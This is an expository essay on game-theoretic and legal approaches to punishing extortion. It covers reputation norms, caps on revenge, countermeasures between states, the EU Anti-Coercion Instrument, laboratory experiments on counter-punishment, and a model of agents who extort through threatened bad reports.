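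If mistakes are rare enough, Consistent Standing is the only one of the eight norms that is stable in every game Peña and colleagues considered. It requires people in bad standing to cooperate with everybody, including others in bad standing, until they have made amends. A person who sanctions someone else instead may gain a little in that round, but Peña and colleagues show that this never makes up for another round in bad standing.

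### Refusing help and doing harm

Refusing to help someone is a much milder sanction than destroying their savings. It is also cheaper, since the donor in the example saves 1 by refusing. Permission is enough to get her to refuse a cheat, because she would prefer to refuse anyway. Bob, however, has to pay $1,000 to press his button, and permission doesn't reduce that cost.

*Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) adds harm to the model by letting donors help, do nothing, or punish the recipient at a loss to themselves. In one numerical example, helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2, while punishing lowers the donor's payoff by ½ and the recipient's by 2. If donors help people in good standing and punish people in bad standing, then good standing is worth 4, the difference between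 gaining 2 and losing 2 (ignoring mistakes).

Suppose a donor in good standing meets a wrongdoer, and observers would excuse her for punishing him but don't require it. She has 4 − ½ = 3½ if she punishes him and 4 if she does nothing, so she does nothing. She will punish him only if she would lose her own good standing by doing nothing. Ohtsuki and colleagues examined all 64 norms that judge a donor by her action and the recipient's standing. Under every norm that supported costly punishment, observers lower the standing of a donor who merely withholds help from a wrongdoer.

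A norm that only exempts retaliation from blame can therefore sustain a boycott, but it won't by itself make people carry out counterthreats. The neighbours would also have to think badly of Bob if he didn't retaliate against Alice.

Such a norm is also wasteful, because every punishment destroys something and observers sometimes pick the wrong person. In the same example, a population that only withholds help has the highest average payoff as long as observers assign the wrong standing less than 25% of the time. Punishment does best when they are wrong between 25% and about 29% of the time. Above that, everyone does better if nobody helps or punishes. If the punishment takes away 2½ instead of 2, it does not do best at any error rate. Ohtsuki and colleagues conclude that groups usually do better by withholding help from defectors than by punishing them, though a group can remain stuck with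 a punishing norm for a long time.

This is a good argument for boycotting Alice if a boycott would hurt her. In these models, wrongdoers only fail to help others, and they suffer when others stop helping them. Alice, however, actively harms her neighbours, and she may not need their help if she can live on what she takes from them. The models are therefore more useful for understanding how an exemption for retaliation affects reputations than for judging how severe a sanction against extortion has to be.

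### When observers disagree

So far everyone has had the same opinion of everyone else. The observers could be wrong, but they were all wrong together. Mistakes of this kind do surprisingly little damage. Glynatsi and colleagues show that Stern Judging is stable if the benefit of helping divided by its cost is greater than

1 / [(1 − *ε*)(1 − *e*)(1 − 2*μ*)],

where *ε* is the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help, *e* is the chance that someone who means to help fails to, and *μ* is the chance that observers assign the wrong standing. If all three are 10%, the ratio has to be above about 1.54. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and no other errors, the norm survives even if the group gets almost a third of its verdicts wrong.

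Private disagreement is far more dangerous. Suppose Erin hears Alice threaten Bob, and Frank doesn't. Alice later asks Erin for a favour and Erin refuses. Erin thinks she has punished an extortionist, but Frank thinks she was unkind to a respectable neighbour, so he lowers his opinion of her. When Erin needs help, Frank refuses. Erin's friends, who know why she refused Alice, then think Frank is behaving badly.

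A norm can spread such a disagreement even if nobody makes another mistake. Under Stern Judging, an observer approves of a donor exactly when the donor's action fits the observer's own opinion of the recipient. Two observers who disagree about the recipient will therefore disagree about the donor too, whatever the donor does. Each new mistake adds another disagreement, and the rule has no way of bringing opinions back together. If each observer independently gets one verdict in a hundred wrong, two observers who start out agreeing about everybody will disagree about a quarter of the population after about 17 rounds of judging everyone. In the long run they will disagree about half of it, as they would if they judged at random.

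Simple Standing does better in one respect. Its followers all approve of a donor who helps, so opinions converge again whenever people are generous. But disagreement still undermines the sanction. If the donor from the earlier example, whose good standing is worth 3, believes that the recipient is in bad standing but a share *x* of the group disagrees, refusing leaves her in good standing only with the rest of the group, which is worth 3 × (1 − *x*). Helping is worth 2. If more than a third of the group disagrees with her, too few people see her refusal as justified, and she does better to help, just as she would under image scoring.

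Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, trace disagreement about reputations to private assessment, noise and incomplete information. They treat reputation and cooperation as matters of degree and derive a condition under which a norm puts its close variants at a disadvantage. Their result assumes that everyone starts with a good reputation and cooperates. According to *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025), the norms known as the leading eight keep cooperation stable as long as there is public consensus about each person. Without that consensus, Judging, one of the eight, splits a society into many antagonistic groups and produces less cooperation than the other seven.

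Ohtsuki and colleagues had seen the same danger in their simulations. When each person kept a private list of reputations, individual errors could destroy cooperation. Gossip, in which the simulated people sampled one another's opinions, prevented this. If they gossiped often enough, the strategies that errors had destabilized became stable again.

The most recent general results do not remove this difficulty. Glynatsi and colleagues assume that everyone shares the same assessments, and Peña and colleagues assume that a single observer watches each meeting and that the whole community accepts the observer's verdict. Their million combinations therefore show which norms work when a community can agree about who did what. Glynatsi and colleagues also describe the evidence as mixed on whether real people regard justified punishment as truly justified.

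Extortion makes it especially hard for people to agree on whether retaliation was justified. Alice can make her threat in private and deny it afterwards, while the whole street may see Bob's retaliation. Even neighbours who know all the facts may disagree about the default, and so about which of the two was retaliating.

### Caps on revenge

Neighbours who agree that Alice did wrong still have to decide how much Bob may do to her. Requiring proportion has moral justifications, and a limit can also change how people behave. In *Revenge and Retaliation*, a George Mason University working paper, Fon and Parisi compared unlimited revenge with revenge under two kinds of cap.

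In the model, one party chooses how hard to attack, from 0 to 100%, and the other then chooses how hard to hit back. Each gains loot, honour or satisfaction from hurting the other, in proportion to the strength of its attack. The harm grows faster, so an attack twice as strong does four times the damage. One party is stronger, or more aggressive, and gets more out of attacking.

Suppose a full attack costs its victim $10,000 and gains the attacker $8,000 if the attacker is the stronger party, or $6,000 if the weaker. Without limits, the party who moves second always attacks at full strength, because her own losses are already fixed and hitting back can only benefit her. The party who moves first knows that holding back would not soften her reply, so he attacks at full strength too. The stronger party loses $2,000 overall and the weaker loses $4,000.

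Under the first cap, the victim may return as much harm as she suffered but no more. Fon and Parisi call this "measure-for-measure" retaliation. The aggressor knows the victim will match his attack, so he chooses the level that is best for him when both sides attack equally hard. For the stronger party, that level is 40%. The attack earns him $3,200 and the reply costs him $1,600. Going above 40% would add more to his costs than to his gains.

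Under the second cap, the victim decides for herself how hard to hit back. But if she does more harm than she suffered, the original aggressor may make up the difference in a third round. The results with these numbers are as follows:

| Rule | Strength of each side's attack | Stronger party | Weaker party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 100% | −$2,000 | −$4,000 | −$6,000 |
| Measure-for-measure, stronger attacks first | 40% | $1,600 | $800 | $2,400 |
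| Measure-for-measure, weaker attacks first | 30% | $1,500 | $900 | $2,400 |
| Excess corrected afterwards, either attacks first | 40% | $1,600 | $800 | $2,400 |
| Highest possible total | 40% by the stronger, 30% by the weaker | $2,300 | $200 | $2,500 |

Both caps on retaliation leave the two parties much better off than unlimited revenge does, even though the parties never meet again. This is because the caps make retaliation depend on the offence. Unlimited revenge is more frightening, but it gives an aggressor no reason to do a little harm instead of a lot.

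Both sides still attack despite the caps, because in this model they benefit from doing so. A much weaker party can end up with a loss. If a full attack were worth only $3,000 to her, being attacked first by the stronger party would leave her $400 worse off than if there had been no fight.

The choice of cap also affects who controls the level of violence. When the parties correct excesses afterwards, the stronger one controls it, since he can always hit back harder than he was hit and accept the correction. Under measure-for-measure, whoever attacks first controls it. Measure-for-measure therefore protects the weak from being drawn into a bigger fight than they wanted, but it also makes it safer for them to start a fight. The party who values a full attack at $3,000 would gain $225 by attacking first under measure-for-measure, but would lose $400 if excesses were corrected afterwards.

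According to Fon and Parisi, limits on the amount of revenge came late. Early custom often required only that the punishment be of the same kind as the offence, and avengers could inflict it several times over. Under such a custom, an accident could start a long feud. Parisi has suggested elsewhere that the later one-for-one rule may have developed to stop spirals of violence between people with different ideas of fair retaliation. This rule, "an eye for an eye", was easier to check, partly because it ignored how much each person valued an eye.

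That biblical rule set a minimum as well as a maximum, because the victim or his family had a duty to retaliate. Fon and Parisi's model doesn't need such a duty because its victims benefit from revenge. But Bob loses $1,000 by retaliating, so a cap alone would make little difference to him.

A strict one-for-one limit also deters less when aggressors often escape retaliation. In the numerical example, if the victim hit back only half the time, the stronger party would attack at 80% instead of 40%. Fon and Parisi mention such enforcement errors as a possible reason people want to inflict more harm than they suffered.

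The same limit works poorly for extortion. If Bob refuses to pay and Alice destroys his $10,000, a one-for-one cap would let him destroy $10,000 of hers, five times what his button can destroy. If he pays, he has lost only $1,000, and taking $1,000 from her won't deter her if she sometimes gets away with it. A cap based on the harm done therefore gives little protection to targets who pay, although successful extortionists are the ones who most need deterring.

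### Countermeasures between states

The UN Charter of 1945 contains a norm of this kind. It forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, but preserves their right to defend themselves against an armed attack. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. Sachs says something similar about threats between individuals. So a state may threaten to defend itself, but not to invade a neighbour that breaks a trade agreement.

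For wrongs short of an armed attack, international law permits countermeasures. These are acts that would normally break an obligation to another state, such as suspending a treaty, and that become lawful because the other state broke the law first. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility:

- The other state must actually have committed a wrong, and the countermeasure must be directed against that state.
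- The aim must be to make it comply with its obligations, which include repairing the damage. Punishment is not a permitted aim.
- The injured state must first call on the other to comply, then give notice of the countermeasures and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.
- The response must be in proportion to the injury, taking into account how serious the wrong was.
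- As far as possible, the injured state must choose measures that it can reverse, and it must end them once the other state has complied.
- Countermeasures may not involve the threat or use of force, or violate fundamental human rights.

Bob's button would fail several of these tests. Destroying Alice's money is irreversible, and impressing future extortionists would be a forbidden aim. If he had some way to do it, he could instead freeze $2,000 of her money until she compensated him. This would probably serve him better, since it would give her a reason to make amends after she has struck.

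The articles are not a treaty, and usually no court rules on a countermeasure before a state takes it. The injured state judges for itself whether it has been wronged. According to the Commission's commentary, the state does so at its own risk, because if it is mistaken, its response is itself a breach. That risk discourages careless accusations, but it doesn't make other states agree about who started the dispute.

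A state can also respond in ways that are unfriendly but lawful, such as cutting off voluntary aid. Lawyers call this retorsion, and it needs no earlier wrong to justify it. Retorsion is the closest legal counterpart to refusing help in the reputation models, while countermeasures are closer to doing harm, so it makes sense that the law puts most of its conditions on countermeasures.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

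The European Union has built a procedure for retaliating against economic extortion. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when a country outside the EU uses trade or investment measures, or threatens to use them, to make the EU or a member state change a policy. It therefore covers threats that nobody has yet carried out. The procedure has four steps:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, examines the case.
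2. The Council, which represents the member states, decides by qualified majority whether the conduct is coercion.
3. The EU tries to settle the matter by talking to the other country.
4. If that fails, the EU can impose countermeasures, such as tariffs or limits on access to public contracts.

The second step replaces 27 national opinions with a single public finding, which makes it an official substitute for gossip. The procedure also tends to stall there. In *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a Global Trade Policy Observatory paper dated 2 November 2026, Lukas Schaupp writes that political hesitation blocks the instrument before any countermeasure is proposed. The finding itself does not penalize the other country, but governments know that retaliation may follow and worry about it from the start.

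The targeted states are usually too few to carry the vote. Schaupp's team compiled 27 publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against member states since 2016. The broadest involved seven states, but a finding of coercion needs the support of at least 15. Twelve of the 27 member states do not appear in the dataset, so governments that have never been targets must agree to risk a trade conflict on behalf of those that have.

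In January 2026, Donald Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, six of them EU members, until there was a deal for the United States to buy Greenland. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called for the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument. Trump withdrew the threat within days, and the EU did not use the instrument. The possibility of retaliation may have influenced him, but so may falling markets and talks within NATO, and their effects are hard to separate.

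Schaupp proposes that the Commission should make the finding of coercion, and that it should have to open an examination when published indicators are met. Member states would still control the countermeasures. This would separate who did wrong from who is willing to accept the losses from a response, which the present vote decides together. France and Germany have asked for a new rapid-response measure against the use of trade as a weapon, according to the Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026). Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, reply that the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion, and that the real constraint is political.

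Like Bob's button, such a tool can look threatening to the other side. *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade "kill-switch"* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the EU was considering a "kill-switch" to protect its market, and China responded by threatening to retaliate. The Council or the Commission can settle for Europeans who the wrongdoer is, but Beijing has no reason to accept their finding.

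## Who bears the cost of punishing extortionists

Even when everyone agrees who the extortionist is, someone has to act against them. EU governments that have never been targets hesitate to risk a trade conflict for those that have, and Alice's neighbours face the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann describes measures against extortion as a public good. Everyone benefits when extortion becomes less attractive, including people who did nothing to help, so each person would rather leave the work to others.

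### Ten neighbours and one button

Baumann imagines that Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. He isn't sure whether this would make extortion easier or harder, but he thinks it depends on whether the ten act together. If they don't, Alice may be able to threaten them one by one without being punished, but if they do, she has less to gain from any one of them and just as much to lose.

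Suppose Alice demands $150 a year from each of the ten, and they pay. Any of them could press a button like Bob's, which costs the person pressing it $1,000 and costs Alice $2,000. Suppose also that this would keep her away for the following year. The ten would then lose these amounts:

| | The person who presses | Each of the other nine | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses | – | $150 | $1,500 |
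| One person presses | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Suppose Alice extorts $150 a year from each of ten people, and punishing her would cost $1,000. If one person owned all the money, they would spend $1,000 to save $1,500. But none of the ten will spend $1,000 to save $150, so Alice comes back every year.

If all ten people split the $1,000 cost equally, each pays $100 and ends up $50 better off. But anyone who avoids paying while the others cover the cost ends up $150 better off, so each person would prefer to let the others pay. Up to three people can drop out before the rest would pay more than they save, since seven people would pay about $143 each and six would pay about $167.

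Baumann adds that agents who are more vulnerable to extortion have more reason to contribute. If Alice took $1,050 from one shopkeeper and $50 from each of the other nine, the first would press the button for her own sake and the others would benefit. But if two shopkeepers each lost $1,050, each might still wait for the other to press it. Game theorists call a situation a volunteer's dilemma if acting is worthwhile for someone when nobody else will. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, mention research suggesting that punishment often fits this description.

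The nine who leave the shopkeeper to press the button are second-order free riders, meaning that they follow the norm against extortion but rely on someone else to enforce it.

### Punishing people who don't punish

The neighbours could take turns being responsible for the button, and punish anyone who fails to press it on her turn. Shirking saves her $850, so she will press the button if she expects the punishment to cost her more. Suppose each neighbour does each of the others favours worth $40 a year. If the other nine stop doing her favours, she loses $360 a year, or $1,080 over three years, which is more than she saved.

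The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the word "metanorm" for a rule that people should punish those who let violators off. In computer simulations he published in 1986, a norm tended to collapse if agents punished only the people who broke it, because punishing lowered the punisher's own payoff and agents gradually stopped doing it. The norm survived when agents also enforced the metanorm. José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo reran the model in 2005 and found that running it for longer or changing minor assumptions could reverse the results.

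*Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment* (Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair, 2007) quotes the sociologist James Coleman on why a group might prefer penalizing members who fail to punish violators to rewarding those who do. The group would have to pay a reward every time someone punished a violator, but it has to impose a penalty only when someone shirks. Alice's neighbours, for example, would need to offer more than $850 each time somebody pressed the button, whereas they would never have to withdraw favours if the threat of doing so worked.

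But someone also has to punish a neighbour who keeps doing favours for a shirker, and someone else has to punish anyone who fails to punish that neighbour. If everybody knows which round is the last, selfish players won't give up any of their payoff to punish someone in that round, so by backward induction they won't punish anyone in earlier rounds either.

The economist Dilip Abreu found a solution in the 1980s for games with no known last round. His penal codes specify one course of play for normal times and one punishment for each player. A player who departs from what she is supposed to do triggers her own punishment, whether she extorted someone, failed to press the button, or did favours for someone who had failed to press it. Alice and the ten neighbours therefore need only eleven punishments, however many levels of enforcement there are. If a player resists her punishment, it starts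 again from the beginning. A player who takes a loss to punish someone else is rewarded in later rounds, because the others go on treating her well.

This works only if the players care enough about the future. A neighbour who is moving away in a year saves $850 by shirking and loses only $360. Everyone also has to know whose turn it was and whether she pressed the button, so private disagreements would damage a penal code as they do reputations.

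### How the same rules can protect a racket

Metanorms and penal codes can support bad norms as well as good ones. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, showed in 1992 that punishment can make almost any behaviour stable in a group, whether or not it benefits the group. This happens if members punish both those who disobey and those who fail to punish disobedience, and if being punished is worse for them than obeying. Raihani and Bshary note that researchers have nevertheless focused mainly on how punishment promotes cooperation.

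Punishment could also stabilise paying Alice. Suppose the ten neighbours follow the rule that everyone must pay her $150 a year, and that nobody may do favours for anyone who doesn't pay or who helps a non-payer. A neighbour who refuses alone saves $150 but loses favours worth $360, so she pays, even if all ten think the rule is absurd. They could escape if at least seven of them stopped paying at once and went on helping one another. With seven rebels, each would lose the favours of only three neighbours, worth $120, which is less than the payment. With six, each would lose $160, which is more.

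Alice doesn't need a button here, because her victims do the enforcing. A racket could last this way in places like those Andrighetto and Grieco mention, where people shun anyone who refuses to pay. A norm against extortion could last for the same reason, so the theory gives no grounds for expecting that norm rather than a norm of paying. The theory also leaves out punishers who make money from punishing, and they would make a racket even harder to break.

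### When the punished can hit back

In the button example, Alice has so far accepted her punishment. If there were a one-in-four chance that she would take revenge by destroying $2,000 belonging to whoever pressed the button, pressing it would cost that person $1,500 on average, as much as it saves all ten neighbours together. The threat of three years without favours would no longer be enough to make a neighbour press it, because shirking would save that neighbour $1,350.

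Economists have studied this problem in the laboratory with a game about free riding. Each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. Every token in the pool pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so it earns the group 1.6 but returns only 0.4 to the person who contributed it. Each player ends with 20 tokens if nobody contributes and 32 if everybody contributes everything. People typically contribute about half of their tokens at first, then less and less as the game goes on.

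Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found in 2000 that people contributed much more if they could see what the others had given and pay to reduce the others' earnings. In groups that stayed together, the average contribution rose from 7.5 tokens to 17. But players could not tell who had punished them, so punishers did not have to fear revenge.

Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let people retaliate against those who punished them and found that people became less willing to punish free riders. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did when nobody could punish. People retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments, partly for strategic reasons and partly for revenge.

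An earlier version, Nikiforakis (2004), *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, describes the design. After each round of contributions, players could assign points to one another. Each point reduced the target's earnings from that round by a tenth and also cost the punisher something. Players who had received points could then assign points only to those who had punished them. Everyone played ten rounds of this game and ten rounds without punishment.

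Among the six groups that stayed together, the average contribution was 3.5 tokens without punishment and 8.4 with punishment and counter-punishment. In a control session where players could punish but not counter-punish, the average rose from 6.4 tokens without punishment to 14.8 with it. The 8.4 average understates the harm of counter-punishment, because contributions started at about 12 tokens and fell steadily. By the last round, 54% of players gave nothing, while players in the control session still gave 12.5 tokens on average.

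When the computer formed new groups every round, contributions were higher with punishment and counter-punishment in two of the three sessions and lower in the third.

Punishment was also less likely to raise contributions when the people punished could retaliate. In Fehr and Gächter's stable groups, 89% of those punished gave more in the next round, compared with 30% when retaliation was possible. One player spent 77 points punishing the others in his group, but they still didn't cooperate, and he eventually contributed less himself. In another group, three players gave all 20 tokens in most of the early rounds, while the fourth never gave more than 13. None of the three punished him much, and from the seventh round onwards they also contributed less.

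Nikiforakis points out that everyone shares the benefit of punishment, but only the punisher risks revenge. He therefore expects people in larger groups to be even less willing to punish. He also suspects that free riders outside the laboratory are often stronger than the people they take advantage of. Extortionists are probably even more likely to be stronger than their victims.

### Revenge and metanorms in the same experiment

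Nikiforakis's players could punish someone for punishing them, but not for failing to punish a free rider. Denant-Boemont and colleagues compared the two effects by varying what players knew. Their 120 participants played in groups of four for 20 rounds, with six groups in each version:

| After the first chance to punish | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| No further punishment | 15.5 |
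| One more chance, knowing only who had punished other people | 16.2 |
| One more chance, knowing only who had punished oneself | 7.2 |
| One more chance, knowing both | 10.6 |
| Four more chances, knowing both | 9.9 |

In the second row, players could punish those who had not punished free riders, but they could take revenge only by guessing who had punished them. Some guessed that it was whoever had punished other people most, and punished that player. This version comes closest to testing a metanorm, and it raised contributions by only 0.7 tokens, which could easily be due to chance. The version that allowed only revenge lowered contributions by more than eight tokens. When players knew everything, contributions fell by about five tokens, which was only borderline significant.

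People who had punished little, and were punished for it, punished more in the next round, so metanorms can influence people. Those who suffered revenge for punishing others punished less. Denant-Boemont and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, by Matthias Cinyabuguma and others, that ruled out direct revenge. In that experiment, people who had punished low contributors received more punishment than people who had not, the reverse of what a metanorm requires.

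With four more chances to punish, the average player lost about 41% of what she had earned from the pool and her own tokens, not counting what she spent punishing others. Players would have done better if nobody had contributed and nobody had been able to punish. In one exchange, a player who had given 12 tokens assigned five punishment points to someone who had given none. The free rider replied with one point, the first player with three, the free rider with two and the first player with two more. Players also punished more at the last opportunity, and some seem to have waited until nobody could retaliate.

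*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tests whether people would eventually stop fighting if they had longer to learn. Groups of four played 30 rounds. In one version, players could keep punishing each other within a round for as long as they wanted and could afford to. They also kept the same identification numbers throughout, so they could carry grudges between rounds. Each version had ten groups.

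| | Average contribution | Earnings per round, rounds 1–15 | Earnings per round, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.17 | 23.53 | 22.67 |
| One chance to punish, anonymously | 13.54 | 23.55 | 27.69 |
| Open-ended punishment by known players | 12.63 | 23.45 | 24.34 |

This time cooperation did not break down, but groups with open-ended punishment lost most of the gains from cooperation to fighting. Anonymous punishers needed to punish much less in the second half of the game, and their groups became better off than groups without punishment. Open-ended punishment fell by only about a quarter, mostly because two groups were feuding.

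The two feuds also make the result uncertain. In the second half, earnings under open-ended punishment did not differ significantly from earnings in either of the other versions. The experiment suggests that revenge can delay or prevent the benefits of punishment, but it doesn't show that revenge usually does.

### Explaining a punishment

Players in these experiments usually had to punish without saying why. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016) suggests that this might explain some of the revenge, since people who lose money without being told why may not realise that they have broken a norm. In the experiment, 192 students played in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds, with two stages of punishment in rounds 11 to 20. In some groups, players could send a message with the first punishment saying how much people should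 contribute and why. In others, anyone who punished at the second stage had to write to the person they were punishing.

| Messages | Average contribution, rounds 11–20 | Average earnings, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.03 | 22.64 |
| With the first punishment | 15.03 | 26.55 |
| With the second punishment | 15.42 | 25.66 |
| With both | 14.05 | 25.71 |

Either kind of message raised contributions by about half, and allowing both did no better than allowing one. Players who used the ready-made messages could choose from three reasons for contributing. More than 70% of the messages said that everyone would be better off, and at most about one in ten warned of consequences for the other person. The messages evidently didn't work mainly by threatening people.

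Andrighetto and colleagues compared these groups with groups from an earlier experiment that had only one stage of punishment. The earlier groups contributed 10.65 tokens without messages and 14.46 with them, so the second stage did not visibly reduce cooperation. Groups with messages earned the most, 28.03 tokens, when there was only one stage of punishment, but this was not significantly different from what the first group with messages in the table earned.

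Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison. Players could punish anyone at the second stage, so they could use it to punish a free rider again as well as to take revenge. They also kept their identification numbers for the whole game, so even when there was only one stage of punishment, they could still take revenge in the next round. The experiment may therefore have compared two settings in which revenge was possible, which makes it better evidence that explanations help than that revenge is harmless.

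Talking to one's own side doesn't seem to have the same effect. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, compared individuals with teams of three whose members chatted for a minute before each decision. Allowing punishment and counter-punishment raised contributions modestly for both, but not by a statistically significant amount. People who had punished low contributors received about as much revenge as those who had punished anyone else.

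Kamei and Tabero had two people independently classify the reasons teams gave in their chats, and only the emotional reason reliably predicted counter-punishment. Teams hit back because they were angry, even though they had to discuss it with their teammates first. This doesn't contradict Andrighetto and colleagues, whose players had to explain themselves to the person they were punishing.

### From free riders to extortionists

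These players were free riders at worst, while Alice threatens people. A free rider only keeps tokens that the computer gave her, so if the default is that everyone keeps their own tokens, threatening to punish her looks like extortion. Some players may have retaliated because they saw it that way. Alice could hardly claim to be a victim of extortion after demanding Bob's money, so her neighbours might be less afraid of her revenge, or at least more confident of one another's support.

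But all the players in these games had the same power to hurt one another. An extortionist usually chooses targets who can't do her much harm, and has already shown that she is willing to hurt people. A one-in-four chance of revenge from a fellow student may therefore be a poor guide to the chance of revenge from Alice. The stakes were also small, and the players had few alternatives to punishing. Raihani and Bshary note that people outside the laboratory are often unwilling to punish when doing so would leave them worse off, and that they can instead withhold help, leave the group or compensate the victim.

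Another limitation is that players in most of these experiments could punish but could not announce beforehand what they would punish, whereas a counterthreat is supposed to work before anyone gets hurt. *Threat and Punishment in Public Good Experiments* (Masclet, Noussair and Villeval, 2013) let players state in advance how many punishment points they would give for each possible contribution, though they did not have to follow through. The average contribution was 18.19 tokens with threats and 16.05 without, a difference of borderline significance, and earnings improved only in the later rounds.

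Players threatened far more punishment than they carried out. They each threatened to assign about eight punishment points to anyone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the group average, but actually assigned about four. More than half of the threats included punishment even for a player who gave 19 out of 20 tokens.

In another version, players could compare what others had threatened with what they did, and then punish them again. This should make threats more credible if bluffers expect to be punished. Players did punish bluffers, who then threatened less in the next round. Contributions fell back to 15.95 tokens, slightly below the level without threats. A norm that required Bob to carry out every counterthreat might similarly discourage him from making one.

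### Whether the punished may answer back

An extortionist who says "Punish me and I will hurt you" is also making a retaliatory threat, because punishment is harmful. A norm that simply permits retaliation would therefore permit extortionists to threaten anyone who might punish them. The norm also needs a rule on whether justified punishment counts as a harm that people may retaliate against.

A norm could forbid all retaliation by people who are punished and treat it as a further offence, as Abreu's penal codes do. This would protect people who punish extortionists, and Denant-Boemont and colleagues conclude that limiting counter-punishment would leave groups like the ones they studied better off. But punishers sometimes target the wrong person. In Kamei and Tabero's experiment, players also punished people who had contributed at least the group average, though much less often than they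 punished low contributors. A complete ban on retaliation would have left the higher contributors without a remedy.

The norm could instead let people retaliate against a punishment that was undeserved or too severe. This may be closer to what people already believe. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) asked bystanders to judge punishments in a similar game and found that they favoured retaliation against harsh ones. But someone has to decide what is too harsh, and the person who has just lost money is a poor judge. If Bob destroyed $2,000 of Alice's money after she had destroyed $10,000 of his, Alice might be furious even though most of the neighbours would probably say she had no complaint.

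Hiding the punisher's identity protects her without requiring anyone else to judge, and it worked well in the laboratory. It helps Bob less, because he can't easily threaten Alice openly and then conceal that he carried out the threat. Anonymity also makes it harder to hold a punisher responsible for going too far.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis suggest that the losses from feuds may help explain why groups often give the power to punish to a few people, such as the police or the head of a family. The ten neighbours could do this by each paying $100 to a guard who presses the button for them and is strong enough not to fear Alice. They would still have to stop one another from skipping payments, and they would need a way to resist if the guard began making demands of his own.

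## When the power to punish is used to extort

The ten neighbours could stop their guard from making demands of his own by locking his button away and taking it out only when somebody complained about an extortionist. But then anyone could demand payment for not complaining. Many groups punish people because somebody has accused them, and *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) shows that this practice can destroy the cooperation the punishment was meant to protect.

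### Grace's garden

Suppose Grace hires a different gardener every month. She will live in her house for years, but no gardener will ever work for her twice. In Barron and Guo's terms, she is the principal and the gardeners are agents. Each month has three steps:

1. The gardener decides how hard to work. Work worth *e* dollars to Grace costs him *c*(*e*) dollars in time and trouble.
2. Grace decides how much to pay him.
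3. The gardener posts a message that all later gardeners can read.

Nobody else sees the work or the payment. Let *c*(*e*) = *e*²/400, so each extra dollar's worth of work is harder than the last. The two of them together do best when the gardener does $200 worth of work, which costs the gardener $100.

Once the work is done, Grace would rather keep her money, and only the gardener's message gives her a reason to pay. Suppose a gardener does $200 worth of work for her each month as long as nobody has complained about her, and none after a complaint. If she pays each gardener $100, she gains $100 a month. If a dollar next month is worth *δ* dollars to her today, her future gains are worth $100 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which is $900 when *δ* is 0.9. She won't give that up to save $100, so she pays.

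In general, Grace will pay for the work if *c*(*e*) is no more than (*e* − *c*(*e*)) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *c*(*e*) ≤ *δe*. Honest messages can therefore sustain work up to the point where *c*(*e*) = *δe* or up to $200 worth, whichever comes first. If Grace were much less patient, with a *δ* of 0.4, she could still get $160 worth of work.

A gardener who does no work posts the same message whatever Grace pays him, so she pays him nothing. Barron and Guo point out that much of the earlier research on such punishments assumes this.

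### One threat

Now suppose the gardener can tell Grace, before she pays, how his message will depend on the payment. He does no work all month, then threatens to tell everyone she cheated him unless she pays him $99.

Grace can pay $99 or lose future gains worth $900. She would have paid an honest gardener $100 to avoid the same complaint, so she pays. The idle gardener gains $99, while an honest one gains nothing because his work costs him the $100 he is paid. Barron and Guo's proof uses the same argument for any positive wage. An agent can always do nothing, ask for slightly less than the wage, and threaten a bad report.

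Every gardener can work this out, so none does any gardening. Grace then has no future gains to lose, so complaints no longer frighten her and she stops paying. In every equilibrium of the game with threats, effort and pay are both zero, and the extortion ends too because there is nothing left to extort.

Making complaints less damaging doesn't solve the problem. A complaint has to cost Grace at least $100 to make her pay an honest gardener, and the threat of losing that much is also enough to make her pay an idle gardener $99.

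The argument assumes that gardeners carry out their threats. This is more plausible for them than for Alice, who had to spend $500 to press her button. A gardener loses nothing by posting a false complaint, so even a slight wish to keep his word would make him post it. Barron and Guo show that their main conclusions still hold if agents have such a wish, or like to repay good and bad treatment, or bargain with the principal over the message. The conclusions don't apply to people who strictly prefer to tell the truth, even about their own laziness.

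### Leverage

Barron and Guo define an agent's leverage as the harshest punishment he can trigger with a message:

*L* = (*B* − *W*) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*),

where *B* and *W* are the principal's average future payoffs per period after the message that is best for her and the one that is worst. When *B* is $100, *W* is zero and *δ* is 0.9, a gardener's leverage is $900. He can extort any amount below this, so the man in the deckchair could have asked for $899.

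When nobody makes threats, more leverage allows more cooperation. Once gardeners can make threats, it matters whether working gives them more leverage than not working. Grace's gardeners have the same leverage whether or not they work, so they can demand the same pay in both cases.

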